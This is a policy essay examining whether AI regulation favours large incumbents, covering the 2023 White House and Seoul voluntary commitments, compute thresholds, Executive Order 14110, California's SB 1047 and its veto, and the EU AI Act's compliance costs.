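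Most of the experts worried the industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers were not trying to protect their products with regulation because they had not yet turned them into successful businesses. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many were concerned about the industry's influence.

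The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, and influence on academic research, for example through funding, came up in 10. Some companies told policymakers that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China. Wei and colleagues also found that many companies that publicly supported regulation were much less supportive in private. One congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI.

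This is evidence against the entrenchment claim, but the sample was small and not random. The experts were also describing what they had seen of companies' behaviour, most of which is not public. The argument about unprofitable products applied to early 2024 and weakens as AI companies earn more. The argument about training costs holds only for companies competing at the frontier.

One former congressional staffer gave a more specific reason why a large company might want regulation. It could ask the government to write the company's existing practices into law, which would cost the company little and force competitors to adopt them. A licence based on OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4 would have done something close to this. This reason is easier to check than a company's motives, because one can compare a proposed rule with what each company already does.

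Altman's later behaviour does not fit the idea that he wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that when he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down. OpenAI had more serious competitors by then, so a barrier to entry would have been more useful to it. But the political mood had also changed. The hearing was about beating China, and the lawmakers were mostly friendly to him. He may have judged that licensing was no longer achievable.

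*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often used existing regulation to their advantage. It argues that lobbying by other industries is a greater concern. Lawyers, schools, healthcare companies and media companies may all lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them an obvious place to ask for restrictions. They could then use AI rules to protect themselves from both large and small AI developers.

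More recent research describes the industry's influence as more extensive. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) see it as a threat to the rule of law. They analysed news articles about major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show which methods companies use. Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof also requires critics to show that a rule would have been different without the companies' influence, and news coverage is poor evidence for that.

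### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

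The list also included Inflection, a young startup that made a chatbot; Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models; and Stability AI, a British company known for open image models. These companies were smaller than the giants on the list, but they had also raised large sums from investors. Nobody represented the thousands of developers who build on other companies' models.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises under the headings of safety, security and trust. Several apply only to models "in scope", which in July meant models more powerful than the existing industry frontier.

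| Type | Promise | Only for models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Have staff and outside experts test models for dangers | Yes |
| Safety | Share information about risks with governments and other companies | No |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Yes |
| Security | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Yes, unless an existing reward programme covers AI |
| Trust | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes |
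| Trust | Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | Yes |
| Trust | Research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | No |
| Trust | Use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The July text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of the existing frontier. The promise to have outside experts test a model therefore didn't apply to GPT-4, which was already on the market, or to a new model that only matched GPT-4, even if one of the seven companies made it.

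When the second group joined in September, the White House changed this limit to cover models more powerful than the best one the company itself had already produced. The new wording would have covered a Cohere language model that was better than the company's earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4, which the July wording would have excluded. The change made the promises meaningful for companies behind the frontier, but it still left out any model weaker than its developer's best, such as a cheaper version for wider use.

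The document describes the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues, but the document provides no way to check whether they did. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

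### The Seoul commitments

Governments outside the United States also sought promises. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

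The next summit took place in May 2024, with the UK and South Korea as hosts, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were:

- Cohere, from Canada
- G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Mistral AI, from France
- Naver and Samsung Electronics, from South Korea
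- Zhipu.ai, from China

Companies at the AI Seoul Summit agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported that they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025.

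The list partly counters the coverage-gap claim, because it includes a Chinese developer and several companies that publish open weights, including Meta and Mistral. American law would have been hard to apply to some of these companies, but companies in different countries can easily make the same voluntary promise because no government has to enforce it. If Zhipu.ai had decided to release a risky model anyway, neither the British nor the South Korean government could have used the commitments to stop it.

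Anyone can see whether a company has kept its promise to publish a safety framework. The other main promise, to withhold a dangerous model, is harder for outsiders to check because the companies themselves decide what level of risk is too high.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, such as testing by outside experts or a programme to detect insider threats, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company received one point for each item that its publications showed it had fulfilled, and none otherwise. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

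The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple had the lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting documents.

Companies scored especially poorly on the promise to protect model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, and most companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because it is inconsistent about whether Palantir scored zero or 100%. Either figure is low for a promise that matters so much to safety, since a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one.

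The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they did not make such models. Among the eight that made them, the average was 84%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company may protect its models well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. With one exception, the promises did not require companies to publish evidence that they had kept them. Large companies also have more staff to write reports, so part of their lead may come from better documentation, although Apple's score shows that money alone does not produce better documentation.

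The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Its members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other signatories. Membership raised their scores slightly, because it was the main way to earn a point for sharing information about risks. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did.

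That would fit the former staffer's account of why large companies might support regulation. Forum members had documented an average of about 22 of the 30 items, and the other companies about 12. If Congress had made the list law unchanged, members would have had about 8 items left to meet and the others about 18. The difference is partly misleading, because some items hardly apply to companies that develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for companies with different roles, which would avoid requiring safeguards that a company doesn't need.

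Inflection signed with the first group but scored 37%, the same as Adobe. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which may explain why Inflection published so little. A small company can join commitments at the White House and still lack the staff to carry them out.

### What a promise without penalties can cost

Keeping voluntary commitments can be expensive, because outside testers charge fees and long testing delays the income from a new model. A signatory that does nothing to keep its promises avoids almost all of these costs and still gets the publicity, so more conscientious signatories may fall behind their competitors.

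Companies that ignore their promises face some risks. Journalists and researchers can embarrass them, as Wang and colleagues' scores might. American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely claimed to have tested a model could face legal trouble. But many of the White House promises are too vague for this law to be much of a threat. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. It would be difficult to prove that a company had broken such a broad promise.

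A voluntary commitment places no direct burden on rivals that do not sign. They can release a model the next day without testing it. The entrenchment claim is therefore weak for the commitments themselves, and would remain weak for the White House's 2026 accord with AI companies, which is also voluntary.

If the voluntary commitments became the basis for a law, they might put rivals at a disadvantage later. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed was concerned that the White House commitments and similar announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. Companies that helped shape the commitments in 2023 could then have influenced the legal duties of competitors that did not yet exist. How much those companies gained would depend on whether legislators copied the commitments or exempted smaller developers from them.

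Customers might also prefer signatories, much as European websites kept the largest vendors after the GDPR. A startup could respond by signing too, which would put its name on the same list as Google's. Signing would take little effort, since nobody would check whether the startup kept the commitments.

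## Compute thresholds and California's SB 1047, October 2023 to September 2024

The White House's voluntary commitments covered models more powerful than the existing frontier, but gave companies no way to measure a model's power. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's legislature used the same threshold in SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed much heavier duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

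### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a standard model, a good estimate of the training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) shows where the six comes from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. It then needs about twice as many to work out how each parameter should change.

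Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches the figure Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 38% of the American one. To reach 10^26 with a model of this size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

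### Why lawmakers used compute

A regulator who wants developers to test dangerous models has to decide which models need testing without having any test results. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute, which developers can estimate in advance, is the best available measure for this first decision. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the estimate without seeing how the model works. Evading a threshold is also difficult, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods will usually get a weaker model.

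Compute also tracks cost, which matters for small developers. Heim and Koessler assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At that price, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before salaries and earlier experiments. A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempted almost every startup and university without anyone having to examine their finances.

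Compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, a model with fewer errors tends to have more abilities, and some of those abilities are dangerous. Because each link is imperfect, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only to select models for closer examination, and basing the safeguards a developer needs on test results.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought even this gave compute too much weight. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. It also gives examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

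Such comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability across different years and methods, but they overstate the case against compute. A small model may have processed far more text than a large one, and the formula counts both size and text. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the main argument for compute thresholds: the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a compute threshold will cover the models where they first appear. It will be less useful a year or two later, when better methods let other developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model below the threshold may also match those above it if its users devote more computation to each answer.

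A fixed threshold covers more developers over time partly because computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. According to Hooker, no model in use in July 2024 exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 and 81 would exceed 10^26.

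Hooker suggests a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentile of new models, and an index of several risk measures. The moving threshold would stop the rules from gradually reaching small developers. But it would also release older models from scrutiny when stronger ones appeared, even though a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 could still do so in 2027.

### Executive Order 14110

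The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The reports had to cover a company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests (Federal Register, 2023).

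Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, and the model did not have to pass any test. The main cost was writing reports, and it would have been small compared with the roughly $70 million price of a training run at the threshold.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A training run of that size costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, which many university laboratories could afford. The order's drafters evidently thought that a small, specialised model could pose serious risks.

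Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The government could have used these reports to learn about foreign developers that American law could not easily bind, but the reports would have missed any that trained on their own chips abroad.

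Open-weight developers above the threshold had the same reporting duties as other developers above it. The order imposed no special restrictions on them and called for a public consultation on the risks and benefits of their models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had been in force for less than 15 months, and for much of that time no model in use was large enough to trigger the main threshold. The order probably had a negligible effect on competition.

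### Which developers SB 1047 would have covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million, so the cost requirement would have been harder to meet.

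The cost test would also have kept small developers exempt as computing got cheaper. If a dollar bought twice as much computing after two years, a developer could have used about 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The bill required a state agency to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the agency could not change the $100 million figure, which rose only with inflation. Officials could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train.

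A separate rule applied to fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model by training it on more data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the original training compute. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was about 14%. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, 14% would be 1.4 × 10^25 operations, less than half of what the rule required.

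The rule would therefore have covered hardly anyone in 2024. A startup that adapted Llama 3.1 405B would have been exempt because the original model was below the threshold.

### What covered developers would have had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, prepare a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or caused at least $500 million in damage, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision. Harm caused with information easily available elsewhere did not count.

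The bill would have required the developer to test a model before release and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance. The bill would have required the developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours and given legal protection to employees who reported dangers.

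The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This fairly describes the protocol, but the bill also required a yearly audit and banned the release of unreasonably risky models. It was still much milder than licensing, since developers did not need official approval to train or release a model.

Most companies the bill covered could have afforded its duties. Even if compliance had cost $10 million a year, it probably would not have led a challenger that could pay for a $100 million training run to stop developing frontier models. Delay might have cost more, but the bill set no waiting period.

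The bill also included some protection against capture. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the regulations. One member would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry seat could not have gone to an OpenAI executive who owned shares in OpenAI.

Another provision might have favoured incumbents. When judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The practices of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would then have influenced what a newcomer had to do. But the comparison was only one factor among several, and it would have affected only newcomers that trained a $100 million model.

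### Liability and open-weight models

Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general had to show that a company had broken one of its duties under the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care. This was narrower than Michigan Public's (2024) description of the bill, which was that it would have made companies liable for harms their AI models caused. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order.

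The shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of the bill, because a company that publishes its weights cannot shut down other people's copies. The final text applied the requirement only to models and copies that the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would have needed the ability to shut down a covered model on its own servers, but not copies on other people's computers.

The bill's liability rules were less favourable to open developers. The shutdown rule applied only to models that developers directly controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care extended to "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, whoever held them. If Meta had published a covered model without adequate testing, and someone had used a copy to attack a power grid, the attorney general could have sued Meta. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by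 Silicon Valley* (2024) described both the shutdown rule and liability as limited to models that developers directly control, which is right only for the shutdown rule.

The wording also left a gap, because a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less. Read literally, the definition excluded the cheap modifications that most worried the bill's supporters. A court might have avoided this result, because the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the risks of later modifications.

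Open-weight developers had a reasonable complaint about uncertainty, since they would have had to anticipate misuse before release. But the bill didn't forbid open release, and "reasonable care" is a familiar standard in American law that doesn't require a company to prevent every harm.

### How the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill several times in response to startups, open-source developers and AI companies. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a critical commentary from June, describes some of the early changes. Anthropic asked for more changes in July, and Wiener accepted many of them in August.

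| Objection | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods could bring cheap models under the law | A model could also qualify through similar performance to the largest models | No performance test; training compute has to cost more than $100 million |
| Startups that adapt models could count as developers | No minimum spending on fine-tuning | Fine-tuning has to cost more than $10 million |
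| Open-weight developers can't recall copies | Shutdown wording that critics feared would reach copies held by others | Shutdown applies only to models the developer controls |
| A mistake in a filing could be a crime | Statements under penalty of perjury | Signed statements with no perjury clause |
| A new regulator would have too much power | A Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board that approves regulations |

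Removing the performance test widened the coverage gap more than any other change. The test might have covered a startup that found a cheaper way to match the leading models, which would have seriously burdened a company that could challenge an incumbent. But no other part of the definition could have covered an equally capable model built on a smaller budget.

The Heritage Foundation's commentary acknowledges the $100 million test but still argues that the bill would make it "nearly impossible for smaller companies to compete". It gives no example of a small company that the bill would have covered. It also confuses the total number of operations in training with the number a computer performs each second. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's answer that the two spending thresholds would exempt most smaller startups, which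 was true of the final text.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to companies doing business in the state wherever they were headquartered. Meta argued that the bill relied on standards that did not yet exist, and that it would endanger the open-source models that startups use. Google objected that some of the requirements were not technically feasible.

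Anthropic at first said it would support the bill only if it was amended. In August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although West Hawaii Today noted that the company still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building frontier models, said that California should probably pass the bill and compared it to regulation of other products that might endanger the public.

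Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, and Y Combinator organised a letter of opposition from more than a hundred startups. Most of the startups they backed were too small for the bill to cover, but many built products on open-weight models. If the threat of liability had stopped Meta from publishing its next large model, these startups might have had to buy access to models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

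This was a better entrenchment argument than the complaint about compliance costs, because it could hold even if the law did not cover small companies. But it held only if Meta withheld models. The bill would have affected only models well beyond Llama 3.1 405B, and Llama 3.1 405B would have remained available regardless.

Academics also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported it and considered its requirements a minimum. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would harm open-source development and university research. Li had a financial interest, since she had recently founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but her point about universities did not depend on it. Few universities can train large models, so their researchers need access to the weights of models that companies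 have trained.

### What the opposition shows about capture

The incumbents' opposition is fairly strong evidence that they did not see SB 1047 as a way to keep out rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the few companies likely to train a covered model, so they would have paid for audits while most of their smaller competitors paid nothing. Under Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm has no reason to want such a rule. Opposing the bill also hurt OpenAI's reputation, because two former employees publicly criticised the company for doing so after Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation.

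It is much harder to tell from the same evidence whether they wanted other kinds of regulation. OpenAI asked for federal rules, and a company may oppose one law because it hopes for a more convenient one. A federal licence with a low threshold, for example, might have burdened smaller rivals in a way that SB 1047 did not.

Anthropic's support is harder to interpret. The company already had a written policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so complying with the bill would have taken it less work than a company without one. Wei and colleagues had heard from a former congressional staffer that companies might favour such rules. But OpenAI had published a similar framework in 2023 and still opposed the bill, so existing policies cannot explain why the two companies disagreed.

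Anthropic's influence on the text is clearer than its motives. It had asked for weaker pre-harm enforcement and the removal of the proposed Frontier Model Division, and Wiener largely agreed. Carpenter and Moss would treat this as possible corrosive capture if there were evidence that the public interest required the stronger version. The changes would have reduced the burden on every covered developer, including Anthropic's competitors, so they don't support the claim that Anthropic was using the bill to exclude rivals.

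### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so a large model performing a simple task would face strict standards while a small one making important decisions about people would not.

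The first objection had some support. Executive Order 14110 had set a much lower threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 had no equivalent. The California bill would not have covered a biological model that cost $70,000 to train, whatever it could do, because that was less than a thousandth of the bill's cost threshold. But Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model and wrote only that such models "may emerge".

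The argument was weaker as a reason for a veto. A law that covers the largest models does not make smaller ones more dangerous, unless people mistake it for complete protection and stop looking for other risks. Newsom could have asked the legislature to add a biological threshold or restore a performance test. Either change would have covered more small developers, and restoring the test would have revived the objection that led Wiener to remove it. Because of the veto, neither large nor small developers had to meet the bill's requirements.

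Rules based on use would also have left a gap. They suit a hospital or a bank that makes decisions about people, because a regulator can find the organisation and inspect what it does. They would be less useful against someone who downloads a model to make a weapon, since that person has no reason to declare that purpose. Heim and Koessler propose both compute thresholds, to find models that might cause large-scale harm, and separate rules for uses such as hiring and education.

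Newsom was also concerned about the industry, pointing out that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against curtailing innovation. His veto spared the largest developers the cost of complying with the bill, and Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. Companies that wanted to avoid regulation got what they asked for, but this alone does not show that their lobbying changed Newsom's mind.

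Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and said a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence. On the day of the veto, he announced that several academics, including Fei-Fei Li, would review the risks of leading models. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received. Wiener instead introduced SB 53 the following year.

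## The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, mainly as a law about how companies use AI. Legislators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its rules on high-risk uses can apply to a company with five employees, but its heaviest rules on models apply only to developers of very large or unusually capable models.

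### Duties on high-risk uses

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others it classes as high-risk. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already have to meet safety rules, such as cars, toys and medical devices. Others help people make important decisions, for example by ranking job applicants or detecting cheating in exams.

The developer of a high-risk system has to assess its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make sure people can oversee it. The developer also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting products.

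Neither the size of the company nor the training compute affects whether a use is high-risk. A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants has broadly the same duties as Microsoft would have for a similar product. Regulating particular uses, as IBM recommended to the US Senate in 2023, avoids Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model. But it gives small companies fixed compliance costs that SB 1047 would have spared them.

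### Duties on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training takes more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Many startups and university laboratories could afford that much computing.

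The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can also put a model trained with fewer operations in this category if its abilities or impact are comparable. SB 1047 lost a similar provision when Wiener removed its performance test.

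The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the basic duties and the exemption for open-source models. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* says the exemption also removes a foreign developer's duty to appoint a representative in the EU.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
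| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must also let people use, modify and distribute the model. An open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use would probably not qualify.

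The Act grants the exemption because open models help research and already give outsiders much of the information that the documents would contain. But publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon does not make the model safer, so under the Act's preamble, openness is not enough to excuse a model that poses systemic risk from the rules. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was well above the threshold, so a similar model released today would get no exemption.

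The exemption can also shift the burden of compliance from one small company to another. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) notes that companies that build high-risk systems on open-source models have a harder time getting the information they need to comply. A startup that uses an open model in hiring software has to meet all the high-risk duties, but the model's developer may not have to help.

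### Mistral and the negotiations of late 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much broader duties on models. Article 28b of its draft had no compute threshold and no exemption for open-source developers. Anyone who released a "foundation model" would have had to show that they had identified and reduced its foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts.

That November, as the final negotiations approached, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, a French startup founded earlier that year, had lobbied for lighter rules. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. Aleph Alpha,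 a German developer, also opposed rules for foundation models.

The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, but reserved the heaviest for those with systemic risk and gave open-source developers a partial exemption. Mistral, then a young company, helped shape the law, but it is hard to know how much difference it made, because the French and German governments wanted successful AI companies at home and might have resisted the Parliament's draft anyway.

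Lighter rules would also have helped Mistral's larger competitors. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted six companies, none of them European, that had used more than 10^24 operations to train a model: Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the campaign for a European champion had served American companies.

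Not all small companies wanted what Mistral wanted. The Future Society, an advocacy group that favoured strict rules, noted that startups were among those who objected to exempting general-purpose models. One argument was that unpredictable models could hold back the products other companies built on them. Lenient rules for model developers benefit Mistral, but they may leave companies that buy access to a model with more of the work.

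At most, this was what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, which is poor evidence for the entrenchment claim.

### Where the €330,000 estimate comes from

Critics often claim that a quality management system costs up to €330,000. *ChatGPT Changed the World* (2025), a commentary from the free-market foundation FEE, lists this among the "crushing compliance costs" that the Act places on startups and independent developers. The figure comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which estimated costs for the Commission before legislators agreed on the Act's final text.

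Renda and colleagues relied on two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips. He described a company with 100 employees that was launching one medical device and had no quality system. The researchers showed his figures to workshop participants, and six of the 11 who responded considered them the most realistic estimates.

His total ranged from €193,000 to €330,050. Slightly less than half of the upper figure, €160,100, is for setting up the quality system. Outside audits cost another €97,650, an information security system €30,000, and documenting and reviewing the product €37,500. Staff training and general documentation make up the rest. Maintaining the quality system would cost €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. A company that already had a quality system would spend less at the start, between €117,750 and €174,800.

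For smaller companies, Renda and colleagues used a simple formula:

first-year cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees / 100)

The study assumes that about half of the set-up and audit costs are fixed. The table shows the results for one product at a company with no quality system. The totals for 50 and 100 employees come from the study, and the figures for ten employees follow from the same formula.

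| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000 to €252,000 | €17,700 to €25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000 to €319,000 | €4,300 to €6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000 to €401,000 | €2,600 to €4,000 |

The smallest company pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest. This supports the fixed-cost argument, although the result depends heavily on which costs are assumed to be fixed. Renda and colleagues warned that a quality system could create a barrier to entry in industries that previously had little regulation. They thought it would deter new companies more than those that had already invested, but cautioned against overstating the effect.

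The estimate applies to far fewer companies than FEE suggests. The Act requires a quality management system only from developers of high-risk systems, so someone who makes an ordinary chatbot doesn't need one. Most developers of high-risk software for hiring or education can also assess their own compliance. Without the external audits and product review, the highest estimate falls from about €330,000 to €225,000.

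FEE also cites "annual independent audits at €23,000 per model". This figure is probably the study's upper estimate for having an outside body examine and certify a product. In the study, such an examination is an alternative to certification through a quality system, so a company would not normally pay for both. The examination is also not an annual cost.

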